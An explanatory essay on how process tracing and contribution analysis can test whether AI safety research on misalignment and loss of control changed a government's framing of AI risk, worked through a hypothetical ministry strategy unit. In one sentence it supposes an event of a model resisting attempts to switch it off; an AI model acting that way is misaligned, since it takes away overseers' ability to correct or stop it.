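# Process tracing and contribution analysis: showing whether AI safety research changed how officials see AI risk

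## What it means to say that research changed how officials see a risk

Process tracing and contribution analysis are methods for explaining why something happened when it happened only once. Political scientists developed process tracing to explain single historical events, such as the peaceful end of the Cold War. Evaluators, who judge whether public programmes achieve their aims, developed contribution analysis. Together, the methods can help people who do or fund AI safety research judge whether it changed how governments understand the dangers of AI.

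A hypothetical government's strategy papers treat AI as a source of economic growth, with some attention to privacy and biased decisions. Two years later, its ministers speak of a risk that AI could cause human extinction, and its civil servants draft plans around that risk. (Britain changed in roughly this way between 2021 and 2023.) In the meantime, researchers published arguments that advanced AI might escape human control, the heads of AI companies told ministers much the same in private, and one company released a chatbot that ministers could try. Any one of these, or a combination, could explain the change. The executives may have got the argument from the researchers, and the ministers may have listened to either group only because of the chatbot. The dates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because all three events came before the change.

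### Words, frames, beliefs and policies

The research in question is conceptual safety work, which supplies arguments, concepts or scenarios about AI risk. One such concept is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. Measurements, such as a test of whether a model can find flaws in software, are not conceptual work, and neither are products or campaigns. One person can do several of these things. For example, a philosopher might write a paper on loss of control and then spend a year lobbying for a bill. If the bill's sponsors changed their minds, it matters whether they did so because of the paper or the lobbying.

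Such work may change how officials frame AI risk. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable in a text, to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. An official's frame is therefore a view of what the danger is, what causes it, who is responsible and what would remedy it. Under an older frame for AI, the danger might be unfair decisions about loans or jobs, the cause poor data, the responsible party the bank or employer using the system, and the remedy stricter enforcement of discrimination law. Under a newer one, the danger is loss of control,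 the cause is that developers cannot reliably give powerful systems the goals they intend, the responsible parties are the few companies building those systems, and the remedy is testing before release or a limit on development.

A new word in a speech is not enough to show that officials have changed their frame. A minister can say "extinction" because a speechwriter liked the word, while the department still treats AI as a branch of privacy law. An investigator has to look for the other parts of a frame, such as a new account of the cause or a request for a different remedy. Entman allowed that a single text need not contain every part, so the investigator has to read a series of documents rather than one speech.

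An official's beliefs can also differ from the way official papers frame a risk. An official may write papers within a frame that he privately doubts, or worry for years about a danger that never appears in his department's papers. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience's thinking. Similarly, a minister's text may not reflect what the minister thinks.

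Policy can also change without a change in frame, as when a government funds a safety institute mainly to attract AI companies, and a frame can change without leading to a new law. But the boundary between frame and policy is less clear than the others. *The powers of problem definition* (Weiss 1989) treats defining a problem as a prelude to policymaking, a part of the process, and one of its outcomes. If a cabinet adds loss of control to its official list of national risks, for example, that document is both the new frame and the new policy.

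### Two ways officials use research

A different Weiss, Carol Weiss of Harvard University, spent part of her career studying how research reaches officials. In the 1960s the United States government asked her to evaluate a War on Poverty programme. Dale (2003) reports in *In Conversation* that she delivered three volumes and heard nothing back.

Her explanation rests on a distinction between using research to make a particular choice and absorbing research that slowly alters how one understands a problem. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), an American review of the field, lists these as instrumental and conceptual use. (The second term describes what officials do with research, whereas "conceptual safety work" describes the research itself. Officials can use a measurement conceptually, and they can lift a definition out of a conceptual paper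 and put it straight into a regulation.)

Instrumental use is rare because it requires many conditions to hold at once. According to AcaWiki's summary, Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) lists them: a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that reach those officials before they decide, are in a form they understand, and do not offend strong political interests.

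*Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports on interviews in which Weiss and her colleagues asked 155 people in senior posts at federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research in their decisions. Although the interviewers pressed for specifics to the point, Weiss admitted, of "verging on nagging", only 7% described a specific use. One federal official, for example, connected data on the treatment of alcoholics to his institute's emphasis on outpatient care. Another 50% said they used research and described the use in general terms, such as keeping up with the field, while 10% said they used it constantly but could give no example. A further 22% denied conscious use but thought that research had entered their thinking anyway, and 11% rejected it outright.

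Weiss gave two reasons why the link between research and policy was so hard to identify. First, people forget where their ideas came from. Even scientists, whose profession requires them to cite sources, struggle to trace the origins of their own ideas, and officials don't have that habit. Second, many policies emerge from small, uncoordinated steps by staff in many offices, each drawing on what they happen to know. No one chooses the policy as a whole, so there is no single decision that a study could have informed.

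The officials were describing their own thinking, and a sceptic could read some of their answers as politeness towards the interviewer. Weiss considered that possibility and rejected it based on the rest of the interviews. Her officials were also specialists who followed research as part of their job, so a study could reach them more easily than an AI safety paper can reach a minister with a dozen other subjects to master. If even the specialists could seldom name a study, a minister's failure to cite one is weak evidence that no study mattered.

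Slow influence of this kind also has many sources. Officials absorb a general idea that recurs across many studies, often through an intermediary, a person or body that carries ideas from researchers to government. A minister's remark about losing control of AI might come from academic papers, a popular book about them, a company executive who read the book and an adviser who once worked with one of the academics. An idea can lose its qualifications along the way, and Weiss thought the result could be "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment.

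If influential research normally leaves no citation, missing citations cannot refute a claim of influence, and a funder could take credit for almost any shift in official thinking. The claim becomes testable only when the investigator says what other traces the influence should have left. Citations that do exist can also mislead. The National Research Council shares the view that officials more often use science to justify an opinion they already hold than to form a new one, so they may have added a safety paper to a white paper's footnotes after they had made up their minds.

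### Attribution and contribution

Attributing an outcome means assigning it, or a measured share of it, to one cause. In a drug trial, researchers do this by comparing patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not. The second group stands in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the first group without the drug. For the government in the puzzle, the counterfactual is the same two years if nobody had written the safety research, which nobody can observe. Other countries are poor substitutes because their officials could read the same papers and try the same chatbot, and they had different advisers, companies and elections. Evaluators of ordinary programmes face a related problem. Befani and Mayne noted in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014) that an evaluation often begins when the programme is already in place, and that some programmes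 aim at the whole population, which leaves no one to compare.

To make a contribution claim is to say only that a piece of work was one of the causes of an outcome, and to specify how it contributed. Befani and Mayne use the term "causal package" for a set of factors that together are enough, or probably enough, to produce the result. Suppose that the safety argument, the chatbot and a receptive adviser together changed how the government framed AI risk, and would have failed to do so if any one of them had been missing. The argument then made a difference, though it would not have been enough alone. The same change might also have happened without the argument, for example if a serious accident had led officials to the same view.

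The example also shows why it can be a mistake to ask what percentage of a change is due to each cause. Removing either the argument or the chatbot would eliminate the whole change. By that measure, each accounts for 100% of the change, and the shares add up to 200%.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, a guide for practitioners, therefore recommends the method for asking whether an intervention made an important contribution to a result, and advises against using it to ask whether the intervention caused the result or to quantify how much of the result it caused. One of the guide's examples resembles the AI case. Evaluators wanted to know whether two forestry research centres had contributed to sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. They mapped five routes by which research could have had an effect, interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and made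 three case studies. They found that the centres made their most significant contributions through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. Research is easier to spot in written rules like these than in a minister's general outlook, so the AI case is probably harder.

### Two methods for a single case

Without a comparison group, investigators have to find evidence inside the case. Within-case inference means drawing conclusions about causes from the details of how one event unfolded. Here, those details might include successive drafts of a speech, the date an adviser circulated a paper, or a minister's notes of a meeting with a company. If "loss of control" entered the draft the day after the adviser circulated the paper, and a month before any executive visited, the phrase more likely came from the paper than from the executives.

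Process tracing is a disciplined form of this reasoning. An investigator takes several explanations of one outcome, works out what each implies about the steps between cause and result, and checks the record for those steps. Investigators use a set of named tests to decide how much each piece of evidence can prove. Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015) traces the term to American cognitive psychology in the late 1960s or early 1970s, where it meant techniques for following the intermediate steps of a person's thinking. In 1979 the Stanford political scientist Alexander George borrowed it to describe the use of evidence within historical case studies. The practice is far older, and Bennett and Checkel found something like it in Thucydides. Using the term does not guarantee careful work, and they complained that many political scientists invoked it without explaining how they had applied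 the method.

Contribution analysis grew out of governments' efforts to account for results. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who worked with the federal auditor-general, proposed it in 1999 and developed it in the journal article *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001). Readers of a department's performance figures tend to assume that its programme produced them, and Mayne wanted managers to be able to support that assumption with an argument. According to *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2011), he at first aimed only to build a credible "performance story", largely from data managers already had, and still thought experiments were the best way to settle attribution. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) dates his open scepticism about experiments as the gold standard to around 2008. By 2011 he was offering the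 method as an alternative where experiments were impractical or inappropriate.

An evaluator using Mayne's method writes down a theory of change, which is the sequence of steps by which an activity should lead to an outcome, and the assumptions behind each step. The evaluator then gathers evidence on every link and on other influences, and returns to the weak points. Calling the research an essential part of a package of causes implies that the package would have failed without it. This is a counterfactual claim, so Mayne's view that the method involves no counterfactual argument is truer of its design, which has no comparison group, than of what its conclusions mean.

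In process tracing, the investigator usually starts with an outcome and several possible causes, while in contribution analysis the evaluator starts with a programme and follows its expected effects forward. Starting with the programme keeps the whole causal chain in view, but it also tempts the evaluator to conclude that the programme mattered. Contribution analysis, Mayne's method, prescribes no particular technique for judging evidence, and process tracing supplies one. Befani and Mayne therefore proposed using contribution analysis as the framework and process tracing to test its links. They illustrated the combination with a hypothetical girls' education programme, so their article does not show how well it works on a real dispute.

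Conceptual safety work fits this scheme imperfectly. Unlike a school programme, which has managers, a budget and a plan, a body of arguments about AI comes from scattered authors, many of whom never planned to influence a government. The investigator therefore has to reconstruct the theory of change afterwards. Befani and Mayne accepted such reconstruction, though they thought it better to write the theory while planning the programme.

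For the government in the puzzle, the investigator first specifies the research, the officials and the part of the frame that the claim is about. The investigator then lists the rival explanations before looking for evidence, because a document that looks impressive by itself may be just as consistent with influence from the executives or the chatbot. Next, the investigator sets out who would have had to read or hear what, from whom and when, and chooses tests that could distinguish the research from its rivals. Serious collection of evidence starts only after that, because someone who picks the tests after reading the files can always pick ones that the favoured explanation passes. The investigator will often have to return to an earlier stage when new documents turn up, perhaps to add a rival that nobody had thought of. Once the evidence is collected, the investigator weighs it, and estimates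 the size of the contribution last, when there is some reason to think there was one.

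## Stating the claim and its rivals

The claim that "safety research influenced the government" is almost impossible to refute. "Research" could mean an old thought experiment or last month's paper, and "influence" could mean a footnote or a new law, so someone defending the claim can switch to another meaning when one is refuted. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) makes the same complaint about political scientists who conclude that some factor "matters". Such a conclusion doesn't specify how important the factor was, whether it worked alone or with others, or by what process, so nobody can work out what evidence to expect if it is true. *Understanding Bayesianism* accepts it as a way to start thinking about a case, but not as something to test.

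### A claim that could turn out false

An investigator can make the claim testable by fixing six things: the work, the officials, their frame before, their frame after, the dates, and the route from the work to the officials. For the hypothetical government, the result might read:

> Between January of one year and March of the next, three papers on how developers could lose control of advanced AI helped change how the technology ministry's strategy unit framed AI risk. At the start, the unit treated unfair decisions as the main danger and held the banks and employers using AI responsible. By the end, it treated loss of control as the main danger, held developers responsible and proposed testing before release. An adviser who had read the papers presented their argument to the unit at a briefing in May.

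Because the claim names three papers rather than AI safety writing in general, the investigator can identify features of those papers that other sources lack, such as an unusual scenario, and look for them in the unit's drafts. Naming the unit matters because offices within a government hold different views. The prime minister's speechwriters, for example, may have adopted the new frame a year earlier or not at all.

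The two frames need as careful a description as the cause. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, argued that tracing a change requires good descriptions of the situation at several moments. One of his examples is Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945. She thought that horror at the first bombings had grown into a taboo. Before she could use the taboo as an explanation, she had to establish that people had felt this horror, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Similarly, if the strategy unit's January papers already had a page on loss of control, the change was smaller than claimed.

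In their checklist for students, *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, Ricks and Liu (2018) recommend a timeline that begins when the supposed cause first appears and ends at or shortly after the outcome. Here it would begin when the oldest of the three papers came out, perhaps years before the briefing. A timeline can show that the supposed cause came too late, or reveal something the investigator had overlooked, such as an election halfway through. Ricks and Liu also recommend asking what else could plausibly have happened at each step. If a treaty already obliged the ministry to adopt the new frame, the unit had no real choice that the briefing could have affected.

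A claim that a paper influenced officials is testable if it states how the paper's argument reached them. Otherwise, any resemblance between the paper and a strategy document looks like influence. For example, suppose the claim is that an adviser's slides from May brought the paper's argument about loss of control to a government unit. If the slides do not mention loss of control, the argument did not reach the unit that way.

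But a claim this specific would also fail if the unit had learned of the papers from a newspaper, even though the research would still have mattered. Alan Jacobs, who wrote the chapter on tracing the effects of ideas in Bennett and Checkel's book, warned that the more precisely investigators specify a mechanism, the more they risk rejecting a true explanation. He suggested considering several mechanisms, though this makes confirming any one of them less impressive. Here, it seems sensible to write down two or three mechanisms in advance and report the ones that failed.

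### What each rival would have to show

The most obvious rival explanation is an event, such as the release of a new model. For this explanation to hold, officials must have noticed the event before they changed their frame, and the event must explain both what they came to fear and when. A chatbot that writes fluent essays could just as well have made the ministry worry about cheating in schools, lost jobs or propaganda. If officials worried about loss of control instead, something other than the chatbot led them to see it that way. An event that displayed the danger directly, such as a model resisting attempts to switch it off, would leave less for research to explain.

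To attribute the change to company lobbying, an investigator has to show that companies reached the officials before their views changed, and that the officials moved towards what the companies wanted. What the companies wanted is not always obvious. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reviews critics' argument that AI companies talk about human extinction to look responsible and to escape pressure over the harm their products already do. If the critics are right, a ministry under the companies' influence should take extinction risk seriously but favour a mild remedy, such as self-regulation. Lobbying would be a poor explanation if the ministry proposed licences that the companies fought against.

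It is also hard to tell from public statements who persuaded whom. Technology executives signed a well-known statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists, as Swoboda and colleagues point out.

If the pressure came from other governments, one of them must have adopted the frame earlier and then pushed for it, perhaps by making it the theme of a summit that the ministry wanted to attend. Wording shared with a foreign communiqué would support this explanation. However, the foreign government may have taken the frame from the same three papers.

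Public opinion could explain the new frame if voters were already worried about losing control of AI and officials knew it. If polls showed that voters feared unemployment instead, opinion might explain why ministers talked about AI at all, but not why they talked about loss of control. Voters may also have become worried because ministers did.

A politician can gain electorally by looking far-sighted, even when the public isn't worried. According to the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the critics whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, political leaders also use distant dangers to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present ones. If electoral interest explains the change, ministers should have changed their views first, and career civil servants, who never face voters, should have followed.

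Popular culture is another rival explanation. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to President Biden's worry about the technology, according to an aide who watched it with him. On this account, the film was an additional influence on a president who was already dealing with AI. To show that it was a main cause, an investigator would need evidence that Biden framed AI risk differently after seeing it, and that the staff who drafted his policy adopted his new framing. Even then, the screenwriters may have drawn on the same ideas as the researchers.

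Research and official concern can also rise together because a common cause drives both, even if neither affects the other. For instance, rapid progress in AI might lead researchers to write more about its dangers and officials to worry more about them. Swoboda and colleagues use this reasoning against the claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was growing. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed caused the alarm. This explanation is plausible, although they don't test it and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

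A common cause of the research and of officials' views must predate the research. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so it cannot have caused Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an influential 2014 book about AI that escapes human control, though it may have led officials to read it. A common cause for the older research would have to be something earlier, perhaps the general progress of machine learning.

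### Rivals that can both be true

The sharp claim is only that the papers "helped" to change the frame, so evidence for one of these rivals does not automatically count against the research. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, noticed that guides to process tracing explained only how to handle mutually exclusive explanations, which she considered extremely rare in social science. She recommended working out how two explanations are related before deciding what evidence for one means for the other. When she did this for a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France on the upper Nile, she reached new and sometimes contradictory conclusions from the same evidence. Collier, who had treated rivals as mutually exclusive in 2011, endorsed her four types of relation in a 2019 addendum.

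Two explanations are mutually exclusive if they cannot both be true. For example, the adviser's briefing and an executive's letter cannot both have been the first to bring the phrase "loss of control" into the unit's drafts. Coincident explanations are both true, and neither depends on the other. The papers might have persuaded the strategy unit while a film alarmed the minister, in which case proof that the minister saw the film would not affect the claim about the unit. Congruent explanations work together to produce the outcome. For example, officials may have started paying attention to AI because of the chatbot and learned from the papers which risks to fear.

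In an inclusive relation, one explanation extends the other. Suppose an executive persuades the minister with an argument from the three papers. Lobbying changed the minister's frame, but the fuller explanation is that research changed it through lobbying. An investigator who treats the two explanations as competitors will count every meeting between the executive and the minister as evidence against the research's influence, even though the minister learned of the research through those meetings. This relation matters more than the others for AI because company executives have been such prominent voices on extinction risk.

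The opposite mistake is to credit the research with everything the lobbyists achieved. Companies can choose whichever argument suits them, and if another would have persuaded the minister just as easily, the research contributed little beyond the wording. The investigator therefore needs to know where the executive got the argument and what the minister responded to. If the company's earlier submissions lacked the argument, it is more likely to have come from the research. A minister who asked detailed questions about the scenario, and stayed worried after the company lost interest, was probably responding to the argument and not just to the company's economic importance.

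Bennett and colleagues think investigators should avoid overlapping hypotheses altogether. In reply to Zaks, they argue that even when causes overlap, the hypotheses need not, provided each gives a complete account of how the causes worked. Their example is mass protest against dictatorships, for which scholars have proposed two causes: religious and nationalist leaders who are independent of the regime, and stolen elections. They write five hypotheses from these causes: (1) the leaders are the central cause; (2) stolen elections are the central cause; (3) protest requires both; (4) the leaders are essential, and a stolen election makes protest likelier and larger; and (5) each independently adds to the chances of protest. Three of these include both causes, but no two can be true of the same case.

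The same can be done for the strategy unit. Suppose that the company released its chatbot in September, four months after the briefing.

- Research alone: the briefing changed the unit's frame, and the unit would have changed it at about the same time without the chatbot.
- Event alone: officials tried the chatbot and came to fear loss of control, and they would have done so if nobody had written the papers.
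- Event read through research: the chatbot made officials take AI seriously, and the papers supplied the danger they then saw in it. Without the chatbot they would have ignored the briefing, and without the papers they would have worried about something else, such as cheating in schools.

If research alone was responsible, the new frame should appear in drafts from the summer. If it did not appear until September, that explanation becomes much less plausible, but the delay does not help us choose between the other two. An October email in which an official asks for the adviser's slides again would help, because it is easier to explain if officials were using the research to make sense of the chatbot than if they had worked out the danger for themselves. Bennett and colleagues stress the general point that evidence can favour a hypothesis over one rival while counting against it relative to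 another.

They recommend starting with simple hypotheses and adding combinations only if the evidence suggests that these would explain much more. In the AI case, the combination seems likely enough to include from the start, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An executive might have carried the papers to the minister before the chatbot, after it, or both, and each version is a new hypothesis. The investigator has no rule for deciding when the list is complete. When hypotheses share a cause, the investigator will also often expect the same documents under each, and careful wording can't then separate them.

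Rewriting the hypotheses is still worthwhile. Zaks's four types help an investigator notice that research might have reached officials through lobbying, a possibility that a simple list of rivals would hide. The investigator still has to specify how the lobbying and the research worked together, because otherwise there is little to test. Bennett and colleagues also show that a formula Zaks proposed for calculating with congruent hypotheses can lead to a contradiction, but her types are useful without it.

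### Ideas against interests

Officials might also have adopted the new frame because it served their interests. A ministry that identifies a grave danger can ask for more staff, and a minister can host a summit about it. Jacobs's chapter discusses how to distinguish such motives from the influence of an idea. He calls an explanation ideational if the content of people's beliefs or values affected their choice and those beliefs were not simply a product of material circumstances, such as the advantages and disadvantages of each option.

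By this definition, "event alone" may not be an explanation by ideas. If the chatbot showed that AI was more dangerous, and any competent official would have concluded the same, the circumstances explain the change. "Event read through research" is an explanation by ideas, because officials who had read something else could have tried the same chatbot and come to a different view.

Jacobs concludes from the definition that the investigator has to show that the officials held the idea, that they applied it to the decision, and that the idea was not just a product of their material circumstances.

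Public statements are poor evidence that officials held an idea, since politicians like to present self-interested choices as good policy. Private records are usually better. To show that officials applied the idea, an investigator can look at what they discussed and what they left out. Jacobs did this for the world's first public pension scheme, which Germany designed in 1889. The officials thought of pensions as a kind of insurance and argued about them as an insurer would. Jacobs found no mention in the records of the risk that a future government would raid the pension fund, although political misuse wiped it out within thirty years. Even officials who could have used this risk to support their own side never brought it up, so tactics cannot easily explain the omission. They seem to have overlooked the risk because they thought of pensions as insurance. If officials who feared loss of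 control neglected some other danger of AI in the same way, even when raising it would have helped their department, that would suggest the idea had shaped their thinking and not just their vocabulary.

The last requirement is that an idea should have a source that predates the decision and lies outside it. Safety research easily meets this requirement, but that proves little, because officials can choose whichever existing idea serves them. They can choose people for the same reason. A minister who already wants to lead on AI safety may hire an adviser who believes that AI is dangerous, and the adviser then helps justify a decision the minister would have made anyway. Jacobs suggests looking at what such advisers change after the politicians who chose them have gone. For example, the Keynesian economists who joined the British government during the Second World War stayed at the Treasury,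 and their ideas dominated its policy for about thirty years.

Ideas and interests are hardest to separate when both push an official in the same direction, so the most useful comparisons are between people whose ideas and interests conflict. Jacobs takes his main example from Andrew Bennett's 1999 study of Soviet and Russian military interventions. The Russian army stood to gain money and influence from fighting in Chechnya in the 1990s, but officers who had served in the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest opponents of the new war within the military. They belonged to the same organisation as their colleagues, but unlike them could have learned from serving in Afghanistan that such interventions fail.

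An investigator would look for officials with similar interests but different exposure to the research. Suppose two teams in the ministry have the same kind of staff and the same career prospects, and neither would gain a larger budget from the new frame, but only one attended the adviser's briefing. If that team began to write about loss of control and the other did not, the briefing probably made a difference. If both did, they were probably responding to something they shared, such as the chatbot. If a third team, which had missed the briefing but stood to gain new powers, adopted the frame most eagerly, self-interest becomes a better explanation. Jacobs thinks this kind of comparison can be nearly decisive either way, provided the investigator can measure exposure, interests and sincere opinions well.

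Briefed and unbriefed teams are hard to compare fairly because officials who were already worried about AI are more likely to go to a briefing. It is better to find teams whose exposure depended on something irrelevant, such as a staff rota. If the teams talk to each other, the unbriefed one may pick up the argument second-hand, which would shrink the difference between them. The investigator also has to decide in advance what counts as exposure, since an hour of slides may have less effect than a month spent working with the adviser. Even a clear result shows only that the briefing mattered. If the adviser took half of it from a film and a company's brochure, less of the effect can be attributed to the three papers.

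The order of events within a decision can also help distinguish between motives. In the 1920s, British ministers designed a state pension scheme that would build up a fund, although paying pensions from each year's revenue was more popular and cheaper in the short run. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they believed politicians would spend it, and Jacobs found no sign that anyone considered it again. Electoral interest is a poor explanation for this decision, because the ministers, who needed votes, had proposed the fund, and it was unelected civil servants who removed it. If the ministers had not proposed the fund themselves, the civil servants might have been anticipating their wishes.

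The content of a decision is also evidence of what officials believe, especially the parts that require a sacrifice. Jacobs cites a study by Alastair Iain Johnston of China's apparent turn towards arms control. Chinese officials had met Western experts and taken part in their training programmes, so they could have absorbed new ideas about security. But Johnston found that China mostly cooperated with agreements that barely limited its military and rejected those that would have seriously constrained it, which looks more like concern for its image. Similarly, a government that speaks of human extinction but accepts only measures that no company objects to has given little sign that it believes what it says. However, one ministry may have believed the warnings and been overruled by the finance ministry, so the investigator has to check whether the weak points of the policy match what its opponents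 inside the government demanded.

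## Building a contribution story

A contribution story is an account of how a piece of work and other influences together produced an outcome, including the evidence for the account and its weak points. Mayne's contribution analysis is a six-step procedure for getting from a claim and a list of rival explanations to such a story. Evaluators often repeat the steps. *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026) still organises its advice around them, and groups them into a theory-building phase and a theory-testing phase.

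### Mayne's six steps

The first step is to decide exactly what the question is and how sure the answer has to be. A foundation renewing a small grant can accept more doubt than one about to spend its whole budget on the same kind of research. Befani and Mayne also recommend that the investigator name the other factors likely to matter and ask whether the work was big enough to have had the effect. Three papers and a briefing could plausibly have changed how one strategy unit framed AI risk, but probably not how a whole government did. Mayne complained that evaluators too often skip this step and report good results without discussing whether the programme caused them. Other evaluators accept a question that the method cannot easily answer. Nielsen and Lemire note that the people who pay for evaluations often want to know how much of a change they caused, and the evaluator then has to rephrase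 the question.

Next, the investigator uses documents, interviews and earlier research to write a theory of change. It should show the steps, the assumptions behind them, the risks at each link, and where other influences might have acted. A common mistake is to draw the steps but leave out the assumptions. For example, "Papers, then briefing, then new frame" doesn't explain why a civil servant would believe the adviser. Mayne eventually set twelve criteria for a sound theory of change, and eight of them concern assumptions.

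Another mistake is to start from one's own work. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group recommends first working out how the change happened, then how the intervention contributed to it. For the strategy unit, that means reconstructing how its drafts changed before looking for the three safety papers in them. An investigator who starts with the briefing may treat the chatbot as background.

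In the third step, the investigator collects evidence that already exists, such as published strategies, meeting records and studies of how civil servants use research, and uses it to make a first estimate of how likely each link is and how much the other influences mattered. A common mistake is to count activity as influence. Downloads and a full briefing room show that the researchers found an audience, but not that anyone in it changed their mind. Befani and Mayne also point out that someone with a stake in a project will probably praise it whether or not it worked, so praise from the adviser who gave the briefing is weak evidence.

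The fourth step produces a first version of the story and a list of its weak links. To keep those links from getting lost in a smooth narrative, the evaluators Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde proposed a table with a row for each piece of evidence. In the version that Nielsen and Lemire reproduce, the evaluator records which link the evidence concerns, where it came from, whether it confirms or refutes the link, and how strong it is. For the strategy unit, one row might list the adviser's slides (confirming, strong) and another an official's memory of first hearing about loss of control from a company executive (refuting, medium).

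Fifth, the investigator looks for new evidence on the weak links. Investigators often gather the evidence that is easiest to get instead, such as a tenth interview with a friendly researcher when the main doubt is whether anyone in the unit believed the argument. The investigator also has to be selective, since Delahais and Toulemonde found their approach so demanding that they could not promise to analyze more than a few causal questions rigorously. A study of the strategy unit might reasonably spend most of its budget on two links.

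Finally, the investigator revises the story using the new evidence and decides how strong the story is. If it is still weak, the investigator gathers more evidence. The worst error at this stage is to change the theory to match the new evidence and then present that evidence as confirmation. Some evaluators add a seventh step on using the findings. The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, a brief on policy advocacy, includes this step and also adds rival explanations to the second step, where an advocate might otherwise leave them out.

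### When a contribution claim is reasonable

Befani and Mayne list four conditions for inferring that the work contributed:

1. The theory of change is plausible, given existing research and the views of the people involved.
2. Those responsible carried out the activities that the theory describes.
3. Evidence verifies the theory: the expected results occurred and the assumptions held.
4. The investigator has assessed the other influences, and has either shown that they made no significant contribution or given them a place in the story.

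For conceptual safety work, the second condition is easy to meet, so meeting it shows little. A school programme can fail because nobody trained the teachers, whereas it is easy to check whether a paper exists. Someone should still check that the adviser presented the papers' argument and not a looser one about dangerous robots.

For some programmes, meeting the first two conditions is nearly enough to show a contribution. Mayne's example was vaccination. If nurses gave the injections, earlier results justify assuming that people became immune. No comparable evidence shows that civil servants come to fear loss of control after hearing an argument about it, so the evaluator has to spend most of their effort on the third and fourth conditions.

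In 2011 Mayne had listed five conditions, including a separate one for disproving alternative explanations. The longer list is better in one respect, because it separates two tasks. The investigator has to refute an explanation that would leave the briefing no role, such as a binding treaty, but only has to account for an influence that can share credit with the briefing, such as the chatbot.

Even when all the conditions hold, Befani and Mayne expect evaluators to conclude that the work most likely made a difference, and seldom that it certainly did. One reason is that every event in a chain can occur without each having caused the next. The officials may have received and understood the briefing, for example, but changed their frame because of the chatbot. Some evaluators found the conditions too weak. Nielsen and Lemire report that Vaessen and Raimondo applied the method to UNESCO's prizes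 in 2012 and concluded that it had not matured into a rigorous way to evaluate impact and needed firmer grounds for its causal claims.

Mayne found firmer grounds in the work of the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who in 1974 described a common kind of cause as an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The definition is easier to follow with the earlier causal package of argument, chatbot and receptive adviser, if a serious accident followed by a parliamentary inquiry would also have been enough:

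> (argument **and** chatbot **and** adviser) **or** (accident **and** inquiry) → new frame

The argument is a necessary part of the first package, but it would not have produced the new frame on its own. The whole package is enough to produce that frame but isn't necessary for it, because the second package would also have produced it.

To claim a contribution, the investigator therefore has to show that the first package was complete, that it would have failed without the argument, and that the second package did not produce the change instead. The investigator does not have to show that the government could never have adopted the frame without the research. That claim is far stronger and much harder to support, but people easily confuse it with the claim that the research was a necessary part of what happened.

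### From a paper to an official's speech

A theory of change for conceptual safety work can have six links: publication, uptake by an intermediary, the official's exposure to the work, understanding, private adoption and public framing. The table applies these links to the strategy unit.

| Link | Assumption | Supporting observation | Likeliest break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The papers made a distinctive argument, and outsiders could read it before the frame changed | Dated versions containing the argument, and its absence from earlier writing | The argument was already common |
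| Uptake by an intermediary | The adviser took the argument from the papers | Slides that reproduce an unusual scenario from them | The adviser already held the view and cited the papers for support |
| Exposure of the official | The people who draft the unit's strategy heard or read the argument | Attendance lists, calendars, emails with the slides attached | Only colleagues with no part in the drafting came |
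| Understanding | They grasped why developers might lose control | Notes in their own words, or questions that follow from the argument | They took "loss of control" to mean hackers seizing a system |
| Private adoption | They came to treat the danger as real | Internal drafts, or requests for staff to work on it | They understood the argument and doubted it |
| Public framing | They had the authority and a reason to put the view in official papers | Successive drafts in which the unit adds the new cause and remedy | Ministers removed it, or used the words for reasons of their own |

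Evidence from the early links is usually the most distinctive. Befani and Mayne warn that a programme may leave unique traces only on its nearest effects, because other causes could also explain the later ones. Researchers control what they publish and may influence an adviser directly, but they reach most officials through other people. An unusual scenario in the adviser's slides can point to one paper, whereas a minister's remark that people must stay in charge of AI could have many sources.

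A long chain also needs a lot of evidence, because the whole story can be unconvincing even when each link is fairly convincing. If an investigator is 90% sure of each link, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six held is only about 53%. The research may still have mattered even if a link failed, since the argument could have reached the unit by another route.

A contribution story can break when an official misunderstands the research, and this is easy to miss because the right words may still appear in the final document. An official who thinks "loss of control" refers to hackers will ask for better computer security, while one who understood the papers will ask for evidence that a system does what its developers intended. The remedy in the draft can therefore show whether the official understood the research, provided that the adviser didn't supply the remedy as well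 as the wording.

Private adoption is even harder to observe. For links that depend on changes in behaviour, Mayne recommended a general model from psychology in which people act when they have the capability, the opportunity and the motivation. The ministry's officials would need to understand the argument, have an occasion to use it, such as a strategy due for renewal, and have some reason to make the effort. If no strategy is due for two years, a unit of persuaded officials may publish nothing about loss of control. An investigator who looked only at published papers would conclude that the research had failed to persuade them.

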